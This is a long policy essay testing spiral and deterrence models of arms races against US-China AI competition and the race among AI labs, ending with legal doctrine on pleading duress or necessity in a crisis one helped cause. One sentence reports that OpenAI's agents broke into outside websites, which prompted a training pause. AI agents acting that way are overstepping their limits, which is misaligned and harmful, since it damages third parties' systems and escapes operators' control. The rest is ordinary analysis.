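Germany in the 1930s is the standard example of a rival that restraint did not calm. Until 1932 British governments planned their forces on the assumption that no great war would come for ten years. Within days of taking office in 1933, Hitler told his generals that he meant to rebuild the army and conquer territory in the east. In 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could build a navy 35 per cent as large as its own, and in 1939 Hitler renounced the agreement. British arms were not the reason that Germany armed under Hitler, though a spiral theorist can fairly say that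 the harsh peace of 1919 helped bring him to power and that German officers were evading its limits before he took office. Wohlstetter's *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974) adds that the British and the Germans did not fear an arms race equally, and the side that fears a race less can use the other's reluctance.

Wohlstetter mainly argued against the belief, common among American critics of nuclear weapons after the missile gap, that Washington always exaggerated the Soviet threat, built too much in response and so drove the arms race alone. To test it, he collected the 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet forces that American defence secretaries gave Congress between 1962 and 1971, and compared them with what the Soviets had deployed by the forecast dates.

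| Soviet weapon | Number of forecasts | Forecasts whose midpoint was too high | Average midpoint as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% |

Even the high end of the American forecasts of Soviet deployments was too high only nine times in 51. The errors look worse if we leave out missiles the Americans could already see. The number of new intercontinental missiles averaged three times the midpoint of the forecasts, and the forecasters showed no sign of learning from earlier mistakes. Wohlstetter thought they kept expecting the Soviets to stop building because they assumed Moscow shared the American theory of the day, that about 200 missiles were enough to deter an attack.

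The result refutes the claim that Americans always exaggerated. It is weaker evidence on whether the Soviets were reacting to them. If the American build-up had provoked the Soviet one, a forecaster who ignored his own country's part in it would have expected the Soviets to stop, which is the mistake the defence secretaries made. The forecasts would also have been too low if the Soviet Union had been determined to get ahead. Wohlstetter's period also begins just after the missile gap, when officials who had been caught exaggerating had reason to estimate low.

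His second argument is stronger. Even a government that overestimates its rival need not build more, because it has other uses for the money and may decide that competing is not worth it. A 1958 study had predicted a spiral ending with half a million Western missiles, which Wohlstetter calculated would have cost more than the whole national income. A government may even build less because it expects a larger threat. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of the 1960s, rejected a full missile defence for American cities because he expected the Soviets to build enough missiles to overwhelm it. In the 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on air defences partly because it had underestimated how soon Soviet missiles would make them obsolete.

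The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, builds on his work to attack what it calls the "action-reaction" narrative, the claim that American weapons are unnecessary and make opponents build their own. The institute is defending current American programmes against that charge, so its account of the history needs the same caution as the critics'.

Wohlstetter warned against swinging from understatement to overstatement, and that is roughly what happened. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), by the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had caught up with an American force of about 2,200 warheads on intercontinental missiles and was adding some 500 a year. At that rate it would have had about 7,000 by the mid-1980s, but the figure in some intelligence projections was 14,000. The paper attributes the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s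 largely to the resulting sense of vulnerability. The Soviet Union really was arming this time, though less than Americans feared.

Statistics have not settled whether arms races follow action and reaction. The English scientist Lewis Richardson, whose equations Wohlstetter mentions, proposed between the world wars that a country's yearly increase in arms spending is

*ky* − *ax* + *g*

where *y* is the rival's spending, *x* is its own, *k* measures its fear, *a* measures how much the cost holds it back, and *g* stands for grievances that have nothing to do with the rival's arms. If two similar countries each spend 100 and have no grievances, and if *k* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2, each adds 10 in the first year and the race accelerates. If *k* is only 0.1, each cuts 10 and the race dies away.

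Richardson tested his equations on the two European alliances before the First World War. Between 1909 and 1913, the yearly rise in their combined spending grew almost in a straight line with the total, as the equations predict. But two alliances that each raised spending by a tenth every year for their own reasons would also produce a straight line, so the fit doesn't show that either was reacting to the other. Richardson also had data for only a few years. Wohlstetter offers a cruder check from the Cold War. American spending on strategic forces fell steadily after its 1956 to 1961 plateau, while Soviet forces grew. This is hard to reconcile with a runaway spiral, although Richardson's equations allow spending to fall when a country's reluctance to pay outweighs its fear.

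### What separated the cases

The kind of rival made the largest difference, but the same country could be a different kind of rival for different weapons. The Soviet Union was slow to build intercontinental missiles, quick to build missiles aimed at Europe, and determined to build germ weapons whatever America did. Its caution about one weapon was therefore not a good reason to trust it over another. China could likewise be uninterested in a race to superintelligence but determined to lead in military drones.

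It also mattered whether each side could check what weapons the other had. Missile launchers are large and stand in the open, and belief in a missile gap faded soon after satellites began to photograph them. The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons programme inside civilian institutes for medicine and farming. The superpowers had dropped on-site inspection from the British draft of the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* says that the West learned the programme's full scale only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Checking does not always calm people, however, and Soviet spies gave Stalin an accurate picture of the Manhattan Project that was alarming.

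Finally, evidence helped only when officials let it change their minds and then their plans. In January 1944 Groves told the British that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely. But he could not accept this "as a final conclusion" until someone had explained away the early interest of Germany's scientists and the reports that the country had enough raw material. That February the war secretary, Henry Stimson, told a few congressmen that America was "probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was telling some of them that it *had* been in one, and using the past danger to justify what the government had already done. Work on the bomb continued. Groves's doubts ended only when the Allies held Germany's scientists and their materials, and no government can expect to be that certain about a rival it does not occupy.

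## What governments and AI companies have done, tested against both views

The spiral and deterrence models predict different responses to pressure and to restraint, so each American or Chinese move since 2017 is a small test of both. A response that fits a model's prediction may still have had another cause, so it also matters whether anyone involved has explained why they acted.

### China's 2017 plan

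China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its AI plan in July 2017. The plan's goals were for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some parts of the field by 2025 and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

A spiral theorist would look for a foreign scare behind the plan, and there was something like one. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game that began in China. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times that the match had a profound effect on politicians and made new funding possible. The Obama administration also published an AI research strategy in October 2016, and the Chinese planners noted that the major developed countries already treated AI as a matter of national security.

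But a government can be impressed by a foreign success without feeling threatened by it, and nobody in Washington was trying to outrun China in AI at the time. An advocate of deterrence would add that a country seeking only safety did not need to be first by 2030. The professors' account gives better evidence of imitation and ambition than of fear, so the plan fits the deterrence model slightly better.

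### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration banned the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Amodei used nearly the same words four years later.

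The spiral model predicts that China would respond to the controls by trying harder to make its own chips, while the deterrence model predicts that China would have done so anyway and that the controls would hold it back. China's state fund for chipmaking dates from 2014, so China wanted independence before the controls. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in May 2024. It grew faster after the controls than before them. But the 2019 round followed American sanctions on two Chinese telecoms companies, ZTE and Huawei, so only the first round shows what Beijing would do unprovoked.

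The effect on companies is easier to trace. Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy worse domestic chips while they could buy Nvidia's. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent, and he blamed US export controls. Huang wanted the controls lifted, but his customers have said much the same. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Alibaba and Tencent told investors in late 2026 that Chinese laboratories would increasingly have to rely on domestic chips. Alibaba was already training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek was reportedly using Huawei's. American pressure had given Chinese chipmakers the customers Beijing had long wanted for them.

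At a press conference in November 2026, Trump said he would keep the chip restrictions but acknowledged that China would develop its own chips if America refused to sell them, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

The controls have also done some of what their supporters hoped. Gulf News says that the latest ones have reportedly slowed some Chinese models, and Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind". The controls therefore seem to have given the United States more time but reduced its future influence over China's chip supply. China's most direct retaliation came in December 2024, a day after Washington tightened the controls, when it banned exports to America of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics.

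### A "Manhattan Project", R1 and "Winning the Race"

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI its leading recommendation. It wanted long government contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and top priority for AI in defence supplies. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission who also advised the head of Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission described Chinese work on AI and other strategic technologies at length, but the journalist Garrison Lovely, who went through its report, found nothing in it to support Helberg's claim.

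The spiral model predicts that officials will read hostile plans into thin evidence, as the commission did, and that the rival will become alarmed. However, no public Chinese decision has cited the recommendation, and Congress did not create the programme. In November 2025 Trump ordered a "Genesis Mission" and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI and government laboratories to speed up scientific research.

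DeepSeek's R1 looked more like proof that China was racing. The company released it on 20 January 2025, and it nearly matched the best American reasoning models at a much lower price. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called R1 a "wake-up call". On the deterrence model, R1 shows a rival continuing to race despite the export controls.

But DeepSeek was a private company that grew out of a hedge fund. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the chip bans, and he already wanted to build AGI. Xi invited him to a meeting with business leaders in February 2025, after R1 had made him famous, so the government seems to have embraced the company after it succeeded. R1 is therefore weak evidence about the Politburo, though it is good evidence that one Chinese laboratory was determined.

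Washington's reaction was inconsistent. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China. A congressional committee published a report on DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips that same week, so R1 may well have played a part, though the government told Nvidia it was worried about Chinese supercomputers. Three months later the administration reversed the decision. In a spiral, each side's alarm should lead to a harsher step, but the reversal loosened the controls.

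The White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI at a conference in Shanghai. Li's officials must have prepared the proposal well before the American plan came out, so it can hardly have been a response. In August the State Council set a target of 70 per cent take-up for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, but Li had launched the AI+ policy behind it in March 2024. Nobody has documented a Chinese rush towards superintelligence provoked by the American plan. The best evidence that the plan had any effect is still the complaint Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai, which was about the position of Chinese safety advocates rather than speed.

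### When Washington sold chips again

The return of chip sales is the closest thing to a test of American restraint. In July 2025 the administration let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, and in December Trump said it could sell the much stronger H200. A determined rival in a hurry should have bought as many as it could, while a cautious one should have felt safer and gone back to buying Nvidia's better chips.

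China did neither. Its regulators summoned Nvidia to ask whether the H20 contained a hidden back door, and they discouraged companies from buying it. The Financial Times reported that a remark by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had annoyed Chinese officials. He had said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Anonymous officials are weaker evidence than a published decision, but this is one of the few reports of the Chinese side's reasons.

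China still ordered few chips. In November 2026 the H200 was the best chip it could buy, but Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips. An advocate of deterrence can say that China had always meant to be independent, while a spiral theorist can say that no government would again rely on a supplier that had cut it off once and boasted about addiction. They disagree about what China would have bought if the controls had never existed, which nobody can observe.

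### Whether China's leaders want AGI

China gave up some speed in AI for the sake of independence when it refused American chips. A government that expected the first country with AGI to rule the world would take every good chip on offer, even from an enemy, and worry about independence afterwards. China's leaders could still be preparing for a long contest in which a secure supply matters more than a year's progress, but that would be a different race from the one Helberg described.

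Xi has also tried to restrain enthusiasm at home. In July 2025 he asked a meeting of officials whether every province needed to develop industries in AI, computing power and electric vehicles. In June 2026 he warned of a "loss of control" of AI, and a month later he called on countries to always keep it under human control, as CBS News reports. Speeches require little sacrifice, but discouraging provinces from building data centres could mean giving up computing power.

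The strongest evidence on the other side includes the Politburo's April 2023 instruction to officials to attach importance to developing general AI. The Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, such as the chatbots that had just become famous, so the instruction may have been less ambitious than it sounds in English. An institute for general AI has operated in Beijing with government support since 2020. American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that China had a national strategy to replace the United States as "the world's most influential AI power by 2030", though China could achieve that without AGI.

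Senior advisers also firmly oppose slowing down. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying a South China Morning Post report, quotes Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, saying that "development is paramount". Chinese companies certainly want the best chips, since Huang told Congress in December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. If anyone finds those chips in a secret state laboratory, the case that China is a determined rival will look much stronger.

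The evidence as a whole suggests the government wants a strong AI industry, military uses for AI and freedom from American suppliers. There is little sign that it is staking the country on reaching AGI first. This could change quickly if AI begins to build its successors, and the government could also be running a secret programme, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons.

Such evidence seems to have only a weak effect on how Americans see China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI lists the reasons Americans give for thinking that China is catching up. One is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but she points out that power is no use to AI without advanced chips, which China lacks. Another is that Chinese researchers are going home, but 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at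 American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Chinese models have meanwhile stayed behind American ones on general tests of ability.

On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown how big that lead had to be, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is large enough, the promise to slow down once America is safely ahead never takes effect, and China cannot reassure Washington by developing AI slowly.

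### Talks and chip rules in 2026

China's rejection of a slowdown seems to support the deterrence model, since a cautious rival ought to welcome one. But Leia Wang, a Carnegie scholar, told CBS News that Chinese officials saw the idea as an American bid for dominance. They had some grounds for this, because Amodei's call to slow down came with a call to keep advanced chips from China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) that if America wants China to cooperate on safety while denying it computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

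Even the most cautious government would probably refuse a slowdown on terms designed to keep it behind, so the refusal is weak evidence of which kind of rival China is. An offer of equal limits would be a better test, but Washington has not made one. There may be some room for agreement on such limits. Gao opposes slowing AI in general, but he accepts restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which is close to the limit on self-improving AI that Amodei now wants.

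Chinese state media have also taken up the spiral model. In the state magazine *Beijing Review*, Edemilson Paraná's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) describes a "technological security dilemma" between American restrictions and Chinese self-reliance. The magazine has an obvious interest in publishing an account in which nobody in Beijing intends harm. But Paraná acknowledges that Chinese progress helps drive the process, which most official statements do not admit.

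The two governments nevertheless held a first discussion of AI within their trade negotiations in September, according to China's Commerce Ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) covers both announcements. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" only because Trump dislikes the term AI, and the Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesman who had rebuffed Amodei two weeks earlier, now said China was willing to continue the exchanges.

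Bessent said in early November that he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state agency. On 16 November, three days before Trump was to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

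Despite a new restriction on the eve of their summit, Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate to guard against the risks of AI. Bessent announced afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. The pressure over chips did not stop the talks, at least in the short run. This counts against a simple spiral, in which the restriction should have soured the summit.

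It is less clear that the talks achieved much. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the summit mentioned the military agreement. Both governments had promised another AI exchange in November, but Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, according to Free Press Journal, and the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear in December. A determined rival could have agreed to everything so far, because neither side has had to give anything up. Measures that would distinguish a cautious China from a determined one, such as inspections or limits on computing power, are not under discussion.

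Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him "more leeway" to approve discussions. This fits Jervis's point that states find it easier to cooperate when they could survive being cheated. Chan also thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely.

### How the race between companies began

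The companies' motives are much better documented than the governments', because of leaks and lawsuits. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity was almost certainly going to develop AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The two men and others founded OpenAI that December, and the email came out in Musk's later lawsuit against it. In 2017 two of the other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that they shared his fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create an "AGI dictatorship". They also worried that Musk might become a dictator himself.

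The founders described this link themselves. Their fear was partly sound, because DeepMind had been working towards AGI since 2010, before OpenAI existed, and would have carried on without it. But Google was much more cautious about selling the results. It had a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not release it as a public chatbot. In December 2022 its managers told staff that mistakes would damage Google's reputation more than a small company's.

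By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The New York Times reported that some OpenAI executives had hurried it out in November 2022 because they worried that rivals would release a chatbot first. At least one rival, Anthropic, was holding back. The company, founded by former OpenAI employees, had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic had not made this restraint public, so OpenAI could hardly have matched it.

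Google then behaved as the spiral model predicts. Managers declared a "code red" in December 2022. In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February and combined DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in April. Anthropic released Claude in March, explaining that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. Both companies had been holding back until then, and at least Google decided to be less careful.

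Fear of rivals was not the only cause. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months, and Google makes most of its money from search, which a chatbot might replace. Any company would have responded to such a product. But OpenAI's haste also raised the reward every company could expect, by showing that people would use chatbots in enormous numbers. The commercial race would probably have come eventually, but OpenAI made it come sooner.

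Anthropic's later history followed the same pattern more slowly. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), a former employee, recalls that the company was at first unsure whether to do research that made AI more capable, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to think that pushing the frontier forward was desirable. Zarkesh thinks the founders were sincere, but objects that anyone who believes his own company is the most responsible one has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and that this reason can justify almost any compromise. He is describing one company from memory, and he left partly because he had lost confidence in it, but the change he describes reverses the caution it showed when it held back Claude in 2022.

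### Whether restraint spread in 2026

Events in the autumn of 2026 tested whether restraint spreads between companies too. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after acknowledging that its agents had broken into outside websites. That month Altman also matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators and accepted that a greater focus on safety would have a cost, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). More than 1,100 staff signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mark Zuckerberg saw no need for a general slowdown, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

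Altman's pledge is the clearest case of one company matching another's restraint. The pause at OpenAI is a weaker case, because the company's own incidents are enough to explain it. The statement suggests that many of the people building these systems would prefer joint restraint to a race, as in an assurance game, but they do not set their companies' policy.

Anthropic went further in November. It put off the first stage of training its next model until January to improve its security and the model's behaviour, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, gives two facts that make the sacrifice look smaller. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems,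 had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, even if the company made no progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. Anthropic's shares, which had been publicly traded for less than two weeks, also rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Something else may have caused the rise, but investors did not punish the delay.

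Hours later OpenAI published an essay calling for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the company said its September pause had "a real competitive cost" and complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It wants common rules so that companies do not lose by being careful. Companies in an assurance game would want such rules, but a company that had slowed down and wanted its rivals to slow as well would also call for them.

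Google apparently did not follow. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is not a strong source, reports that Google released four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while its rivals were holding back. An advocate of deterrence would say that Google took advantage of their restraint. But a company releases models months after it begins training them, so these releases show only that Google did not delay finished products. Outsiders cannot see whether it slowed the training of the next ones.

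The restraint therefore spread partially, among companies that had just had a scare and in commitments that others could observe. Anthropic still puts pressure on its rivals by staying at the front, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and a six-week delay has not removed that pressure.

### How well each link stands up

The table sorts the claims by the evidence for them. A contradicted claim may become true later, and several of these could.

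| Claimed link | Standing | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of Google led to the founding of OpenAI | Documented in the founders' emails | Little is left to settle |
| ChatGPT made Google move faster and accept more risk | Documented in press reports of internal plans | Google's safety reviews from before and after November 2022 |
| American chip controls pushed Chinese companies towards Chinese chips | Documented in what companies told investors | Purchasing records from a period when good American chips were freely on sale |
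| The controls gave China's government the idea of making its own chips | Contradicted, since its fund dates from 2014 | Nothing more is needed |
| The controls made China's government spend more on chips | Plausible | The fund's planning papers for 2019 and 2024 |
| R1 led Washington to restrict the H20 in April 2025 | Plausible | Commerce Department records of the decision |
| Selling chips again made China rely on America again | Contradicted by the shortage of orders | Chinese orders if Washington offered its best chips with a lasting guarantee |
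| China's government was already racing to AGI in 2024 | Contradicted by its reluctance to buy chips, though a secret programme is possible | Defectors' accounts, or the destination of smuggled chips |
| American talk of a race has made China race to AGI | Contradicted so far | A Chinese decision to pool computing power, with papers that cite American plans |
| One company's restraint leads others to hold back | Plausible, with Altman's pledge in favour and Google's releases against | Training records from every leading company, checked by outside evaluators |

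## Whether a race one helped to cause can still count as duress

A developer that blames its haste on a rival may be in one of three positions. If the rival is not racing, the duress is putative. If the rival is racing because of something the developer did, the threat is real but self-made. If the rival would have raced anyway, the threat is real and the developer had no part in creating it.

A person acting under putative duress, the mistaken belief that they are under threat, can create the pressure they feared without noticing. OpenAI executives hurried ChatGPT out because they feared a rival would release a chatbot first. They were probably mistaken, since Google and Anthropic were holding their own chatbots back. Both had released them by the spring of 2023. An executive who said then that rivals were putting pressure on OpenAI would have been right, although OpenAI's own release had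 done much to create that pressure.

A racing rival looks much the same whether or not the government provoked it. In the earlier example of a thousand imaginary rivals, 965 raced after the government had raced first. Of those, 300 were determined, 350 were cautious but would have raced without provocation, and 315 raced only because the government had (assuming that provocation never makes a rival calmer). So if a government raced first and its rival is now racing, there is about a one-in-three chance that the government provoked the rival into racing.

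### Why a fear that comes true may have been unfounded

Courts judge whether a mistaken fear was reasonable by what the frightened person knew at the time. Later events cannot make it reasonable, especially not events that the belief itself caused. Suppose a man decides on no evidence that his neighbour hates him, and shouts at her every morning until she does. His belief is now true, but it was still unreasonable when he formed it.

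The British philosopher Paul Grice discussed beliefs of this kind in his 1971 lecture "Intention and Uncertainty". He examined the theory that to intend something is to believe, because one wants to, that one will do it. On this theory, a woman who decides to go to a party has simply come to believe that she will go, and she goes because she believes it. Grice objected that she had no evidence when she formed the belief, so the theory made intention a kind of licensed wishful thinking.

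The American philosopher David Velleman replied in 1989 that such thinking can be legitimate. We normally ask for evidence before believing something because we might otherwise believe a falsehood, but someone who knows that a belief will come true if she adopts it doesn't run that risk. If the woman had concluded instead that she would stay at home, she would have stayed at home and also been right. Velleman called this "epistemic freedom", because the evidence does not require her to believe either thing.

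Grice and Velleman were writing about people's beliefs about their own conduct, but beliefs can be self-fulfilling in a similar way in an assurance game. Two governments that both expect a race will race, and two that both expect restraint will hold back, so either expectation proves correct. A government therefore cannot defend its fear just by pointing out that it came true. If the fear came true because the government acted on it, the government had some choice about which belief to make true, and it cannot also claim that it had none. To support that claim, it needs evidence about the rival that does not come from the rival's reaction to the government's own actions.

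The freedom is only partial, because one government cannot make the hopeful belief true by itself. If the government in the example had expected restraint and held back, it would have been right about 350 rivals out of 1,000, but with the other 650 it would have been left restraining alone, the worst outcome. Although the hopeful belief might also have come true, a sensible government would not necessarily have relied on it.

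### Rules that bar the plea

Legal systems most often deny a defence to people who brought about the conditions for it, but they disagree about how much a person must have done to lose it. *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (Robinson, 1985) surveyed American criminal codes and found them inconsistent even within a single state. Under Colorado's law at the time, a person could not plead that he had chosen the lesser evil if his own conduct had contributed to the situation, even blamelessly.

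Many states borrowed from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under section 2.09(2), a person who recklessly puts himself where duress is probable, meaning that he sees the risk and ignores it, loses that defence completely. If he was only negligent, meaning that he failed to notice a risk he should have noticed, he loses it only for offences that a person can commit by negligence. Section 3.02(2) covers the defence of choosing the lesser evil. A person who recklessly created the emergency loses that defence for offences that require no more than recklessness, and a person who negligently created it loses the defence for offences that require only negligence.

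Robinson thinks both sections apply the wrong test. Someone may walk into a gang's hideout to help a relative the gang is holding hostage, expecting threats but with no idea that the gang will make him rob a bank. He was reckless about being threatened but not about robbing anyone, yet section 2.09(2) treats the two the same. A developer may likewise expect competition but not expect to skip safety tests because of it.

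English courts put the threshold lower, at least for people who associate with criminals. In the leading case, the House of Lords' *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), Hasan said that a violent associate of his employer had forced him to commit a burglary. The Lords restored his conviction. Lord Bingham, quoted in E-Law Resources' *R v Hasan*, denied the defence to anyone who voluntarily associates with criminals when he "knows or ought reasonably to know" that they may compel him to do something, even if he does not foresee that they will compel him to commit a crime. Baroness Hale would have required him to foresee that. She was thinking of a battered wife who knows that her husband is violent but has no reason to expect that he will force her to steal.

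The Court of Appeal later made the threatener's occupation less important, which is relevant here because an AI company's rivals are not gangsters. In New Law Journal's *R v Ali* (2008), Lord Justice Dyson says the test is whether the defendant should have foreseen compulsion by threats of violence, whatever the threatener's occupation. The rule still concerns violence, so it applies to a commercial race only by analogy.

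The corresponding rule for governments comes from the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, which completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Article 25 allows a state to plead necessity for breaking an international obligation only if it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Under article 25(2)(b), a state cannot plead necessity if it "has contributed to the situation". Read literally, this is as strict as Colorado's law, but the commission softens it in its commentary by requiring the contribution to be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral".

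In 1977, Hungary agreed with Czechoslovakia to build a system of dams on the Danube. It stopped work in 1989, pleading necessity on the ground that the project endangered its water supply and environment. In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, decided in 1997, the International Court of Justice found that the danger was neither certain nor imminent enough. It added that Hungary could not have relied on necessity anyway, because it had helped to bring the situation about. In 1983 Hungary had asked to slow the work down, and in early 1989 it had asked to speed it up, about three months before suspending it.

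The word "substantial" is hard to apply when an event has many causes. Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001, and foreign investors in its gas industry sued over the emergency measures that followed. In 2005 the CMS tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity and found that the country's own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis, although events abroad had made it worse. In 2006 the LG&E tribunal considered the same crisis under the same investment treaty and excused Argentina for about seventeen months. It relied mainly on an emergency clause in the treaty, with article 25 in support, and said the investors had not proved that Argentina helped to cause the crisis.

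The two tribunals differed on whether a state pleading necessity must prove that it did not help to cause the emergency, or its accusers must prove that it did. Whichever side has the burden of proof will usually lose. This matters a great deal for AI, where hardly anyone can prove what a rival would have done without provocation.

Barring the plea has the advantage of being simple. In *Exculpation as Inculpation*, Christopher (2017) defends it against the view, held by most theorists on his account, that people should keep a defence they contrived but be punished for contriving it. Suppose a man taunts an enemy into attacking him so that he can kill the enemy in self-defence. If he keeps the defence, the killing is lawful. The taunt is lawful too, and he intended only a lawful killing, so it is hard to say what crime he committed. Christopher thinks the theorists can answer this puzzle,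 but that their approach still lets contrivers off for a wide variety of offences. A court that refuses the defence can convict the man of the killing.

### Keeping the plea and blaming the earlier act

Robinson thinks that refusing the defence has perverse results, and gives the example of a fire. A man drives into a forest in a camper van with a faulty exhaust that he should have had repaired. Sparks from the exhaust start a fire, which spreads towards a town. He burns a neighbour's field to deprive the fire of fuel, which is the only way to save the town.

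Everyone should want him to burn the field, even if he started the fire that threatens the town. If he will go to prison for arson whether or not the town survives, the law gives him a reason to drive away. If burning the field is unlawful, the neighbour may also be entitled to stop him to save the crop, even though the town would then burn. And if a passer-by helps him burn the field, only he commits a crime, although both do the same thing.

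Robinson would therefore let the man keep his defence for burning the field and punish him for his carelessness with the exhaust. The severity of the punishment depends on what he foresaw, or should have foreseen, when he drove into the forest. If he was careless about the danger to other people's fields as well as to the forest, he is also liable for the neighbour's field, but for carelessness rather than arson. He still has a strong reason to save the town, because he would be liable for the deaths if it burned.

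The difference is greatest if the man started the forest fire on purpose because he hated the neighbour and wanted an excuse to burn his field.

| Rule | The man was careless | The man wanted to burn the field |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's law in 1985 | Guilty of arson for burning the field | Guilty of arson for burning the field |
| Model Penal Code, section 3.02(2) | Guilty only of an offence of carelessness | Apparently keeps his defence, because the section mentions only recklessness and negligence |
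| Robinson's proposal | Not guilty for burning the field, but guilty of carelessness for starting the fire | Not guilty for burning the field, but guilty of arson for starting the fire |

Alexander (2011), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, thinks the problem disappears once we judge each act at the time the person did it. In his example, Alice wants to flood Ben's farm. She blows up a dam upstream, which endangers a town, and then turns a valve that sends the water onto the farm instead. She was right to turn the valve, and probably had a duty to, since she had put the town in danger. But she is still guilty because she blew up the dam.

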